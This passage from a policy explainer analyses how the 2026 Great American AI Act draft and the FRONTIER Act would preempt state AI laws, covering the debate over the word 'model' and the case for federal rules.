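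The June draft would have gone beyond frontier law. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) lists two California statutes that have little to do with catastrophic risk among the laws the draft would displace. One is AB 2013, which makes developers of any size publish summaries of their training data. The draft would also displace some of the rules on AI-generated media in SB 942, the AI Transparency Act. Both statutes would probably survive the FRONTIER Act's disclosure clause because it is limited to catastrophic risk.

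### The Senate talks

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different deal. Developers would owe a duty of care, the federal government could block releases, and federal law would override state law. A duty of care usually means taking reasonable precautions, so it could require more of a developer than publishing a plan and following it.

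The wording of the override would determine what states lost in return. A clause against "state AI laws" could override SB 243 and Colorado's hiring rules, while one limited to catastrophic risk would not affect them. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, released her own framework in October. It gives negotiators a starting point but has no legal force. Neither the framework nor the talks had produced a law by early December.

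### An argument about the word "model"

Lawyers disagreed about how much state law the June draft would displace. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft's federal safety rules the best yet proposed but thought its "sweeping preemption" would make it do more harm than good. The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training or substantially modifying the model, and deciding whether it meets safety or capability thresholds for release.

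Bullock expected courts to judge a state law by what it does, whatever the legislature calls it. He relied on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk unaided. Federal law prevented states from regulating slaughterhouse operations, and the Court held that the sales ban in effect regulated them. By the same reasoning, a rule about selling chatbots could count as regulating their training if a company could realistically comply only by retraining them. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly displace Colorado's automated decision law and might displace many child-safety chatbot laws.

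*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, in the newsletter Out of Control, replied that Bullock kept writing "AI development" where the draft has "AI model development". The draft defines a model by its weights and expressly preserves state laws on systems, products and services that incorporate one. A hiring tool or companion app is a system, so most state AI laws would survive even if courts looked only at the laws' effects. Idaho's chatbot law, one of Bullock's examples, puts its duties on operators, who can comply through filters, account settings and crisis referrals without changing the model's weights. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also reads the draft as leaving companion chatbot laws in place.

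*A Missing Word* makes the stronger argument about existing laws. But its description of the preemption as "extremely narrow" is hard to reconcile with the list from Trahan's office. If the sponsors treat labels on AI-generated images as model development, companies' lawyers will argue that other product rules count as model development too. Bullock's concern also remains strong for a company such as OpenAI, which both trains the model and runs the chatbot. A chatbot's flattery may come from training, instructions added later, or both, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

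### Three rules that could go either way

The difficulty is easier to see with specific rules. The table gives the likeliest result for three of them.

| State rule | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | March recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban on training chatbots to foster dependence in minors | Probably void as worded | Survives | Probably survives as child safety |
| A duty to test a hiring model for bias | Depends on who tests, and when | Probably survives | At risk |
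| A duty to publish a safety framework | Void | Void | Void |

The ban on training for dependence is worded as a rule about a training objective, which is part of the draft's definition of development, even though it resembles a consumer rule in protecting children who use a product. The sponsors' summary lists no separate exemption for children. A legislature could turn the ban into a rule about deployment by prohibiting companies from offering minors a chatbot that fosters dependence. A developer might then cite the pig case and argue that only retraining would fix the problem. The state could answer that an operator can also turn off memory, limit sessions and filter out the chatbot's pleas to stay. If those measures worked, the rewritten rule would probably survive preemption.

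Whether a duty to test for bias regulates the use of AI or the development of a model depends partly on who must do the testing. If an employer has to check a tool's results on its own applicants, the rule is about use. If the vendor has to test before the first sale, the rule is closer to deciding whether a model is fit for release. The vendor's case for preemption is stronger if it fine-tuned a model on past hiring decisions, because the draft treats fine-tuning as model development. Its case is weaker if it only wrote instructions for somebody else's model, because its product is then a system.

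General discrimination law would apply in both cases. An employer that could be liable for biased results has a reason to ask for a test even if no AI statute requires one. The FRONTIER Act would probably not block the bias test, because discrimination is not a catastrophic risk. The bill's exception for laws on use covers a law only if it imposes no substantive duties on developers about model evaluation. That condition limits the exception and doesn't forbid anything by itself, though a vendor might cite it against the test.

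A safety framework concerns how a company tests its models and decides whether to release them, so the duty to publish one seems to belong on the development side. One could argue that it belongs on the other side, because publishing a document is not training or evaluating a model, and the public reads it when deciding whether to trust a product on the market. A state could even rewrite the duty as a consumer disclosure, requiring anyone who sells a chatbot to say how the developer tested the underlying model for dangerous capabilities.

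That version might have had a chance against the June draft. It would have much less of one against the FRONTIER Act, which covers disclosures by a developer to "any State, member of the public, or other person". The bill lists the kinds of duty it would displace, which avoids much of the argument about development and use. A list can have gaps, but a company can read it and know roughly which laws apply.

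### The case for national rules, and the alternatives

Supporters of the House bills want national rules for development and state rules for use. A lab trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so one state's rule about training affects customers in the other 49. A hiring decision or a conversation with a child happens in a particular state, whose officials can investigate it. Obernolte and Trahan also promise to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

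The argument that preemption is needed to fix a patchwork of state laws is weaker than it sounds, at least for frontier models, because only three states have frontier statutes and those share most of their wording. The twelve companion chatbot statutes vary more, with different rules on age checks, exemptions and lawsuits, and the House bills would mostly leave those differences in place.

Bullock makes a better case for federal frontier rules, arguing that the federal government can do the job more competently. The Illinois act gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules on audits, so he expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. A federal office could license auditors and revoke the licences of those that approved everything. It could also set minimum standards for safety frameworks, which California can't do under SB 53. Bullock cites xAI's framework, which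 complies but describes the company's precautions in little detail.

In response to the worry that federal officials might neglect enforcement, Trahan's office points to the states' continuing role. Under both House proposals, state attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' reports and could go to court to enforce the national standard.

Others think of the states as testing grounds. California tried mandatory transparency, New York added a supervisor, and Illinois added audits. Bullock notes that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. If Congress had barred state frontier laws in 2024, it would have had no working example to copy. He worries most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when models will be more capable and legislators may be willing to do more. The draft's three-year limit would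 have reduced that loss, but the FRONTIER Act dropped it. The comparison with testing grounds is imperfect, though, because one state's experiment with a national product also affects other states.

A federal minimum that states could exceed would let them keep experimenting and still protect people in states with no law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the June draft would turn such a floor into a ceiling, according to Peremptory's *Congress's AI Bill Wants to Freeze State Laws for Three Years*. The draft set a 15-day deadline for ordinary incident reports, as California does, so preemption would have replaced the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois with a longer one. Under a floor, those states could have kept theirs. The political drawback is that a floor doesn't provide the uniformity that companies and many Republicans want in return for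 accepting federal audits.

Consumer and child-safety groups fear that a clause preempting state laws on AI development would also preempt the laws they support. The FRONTIER Act addresses much of this concern by letting states keep their laws on consumer protection and the protection of minors, but it leaves some gaps. For example, its clause on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and is not clearly limited to catastrophes. If a state required OpenAI to report adult suicides linked to ChatGPT, the company could argue that federal law preempted the requirement. The tutoring company could not make that argument, because the bill doesn't treat a company that only deploys models as a developer. Adding a few words to limit the clause to catastrophic risk would make clear that states can require such reports.

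Bullock thinks most AI safety advocates, and some child-safety advocates, would support the draft or stop opposing it if it clearly preempted only the state frontier laws that the federal rules replace. The June draft also drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

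The FRONTIER Act, like any other pending bill, will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats are set to control both chambers after that (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). They may want a narrower preemption clause or a federal floor, but they would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.
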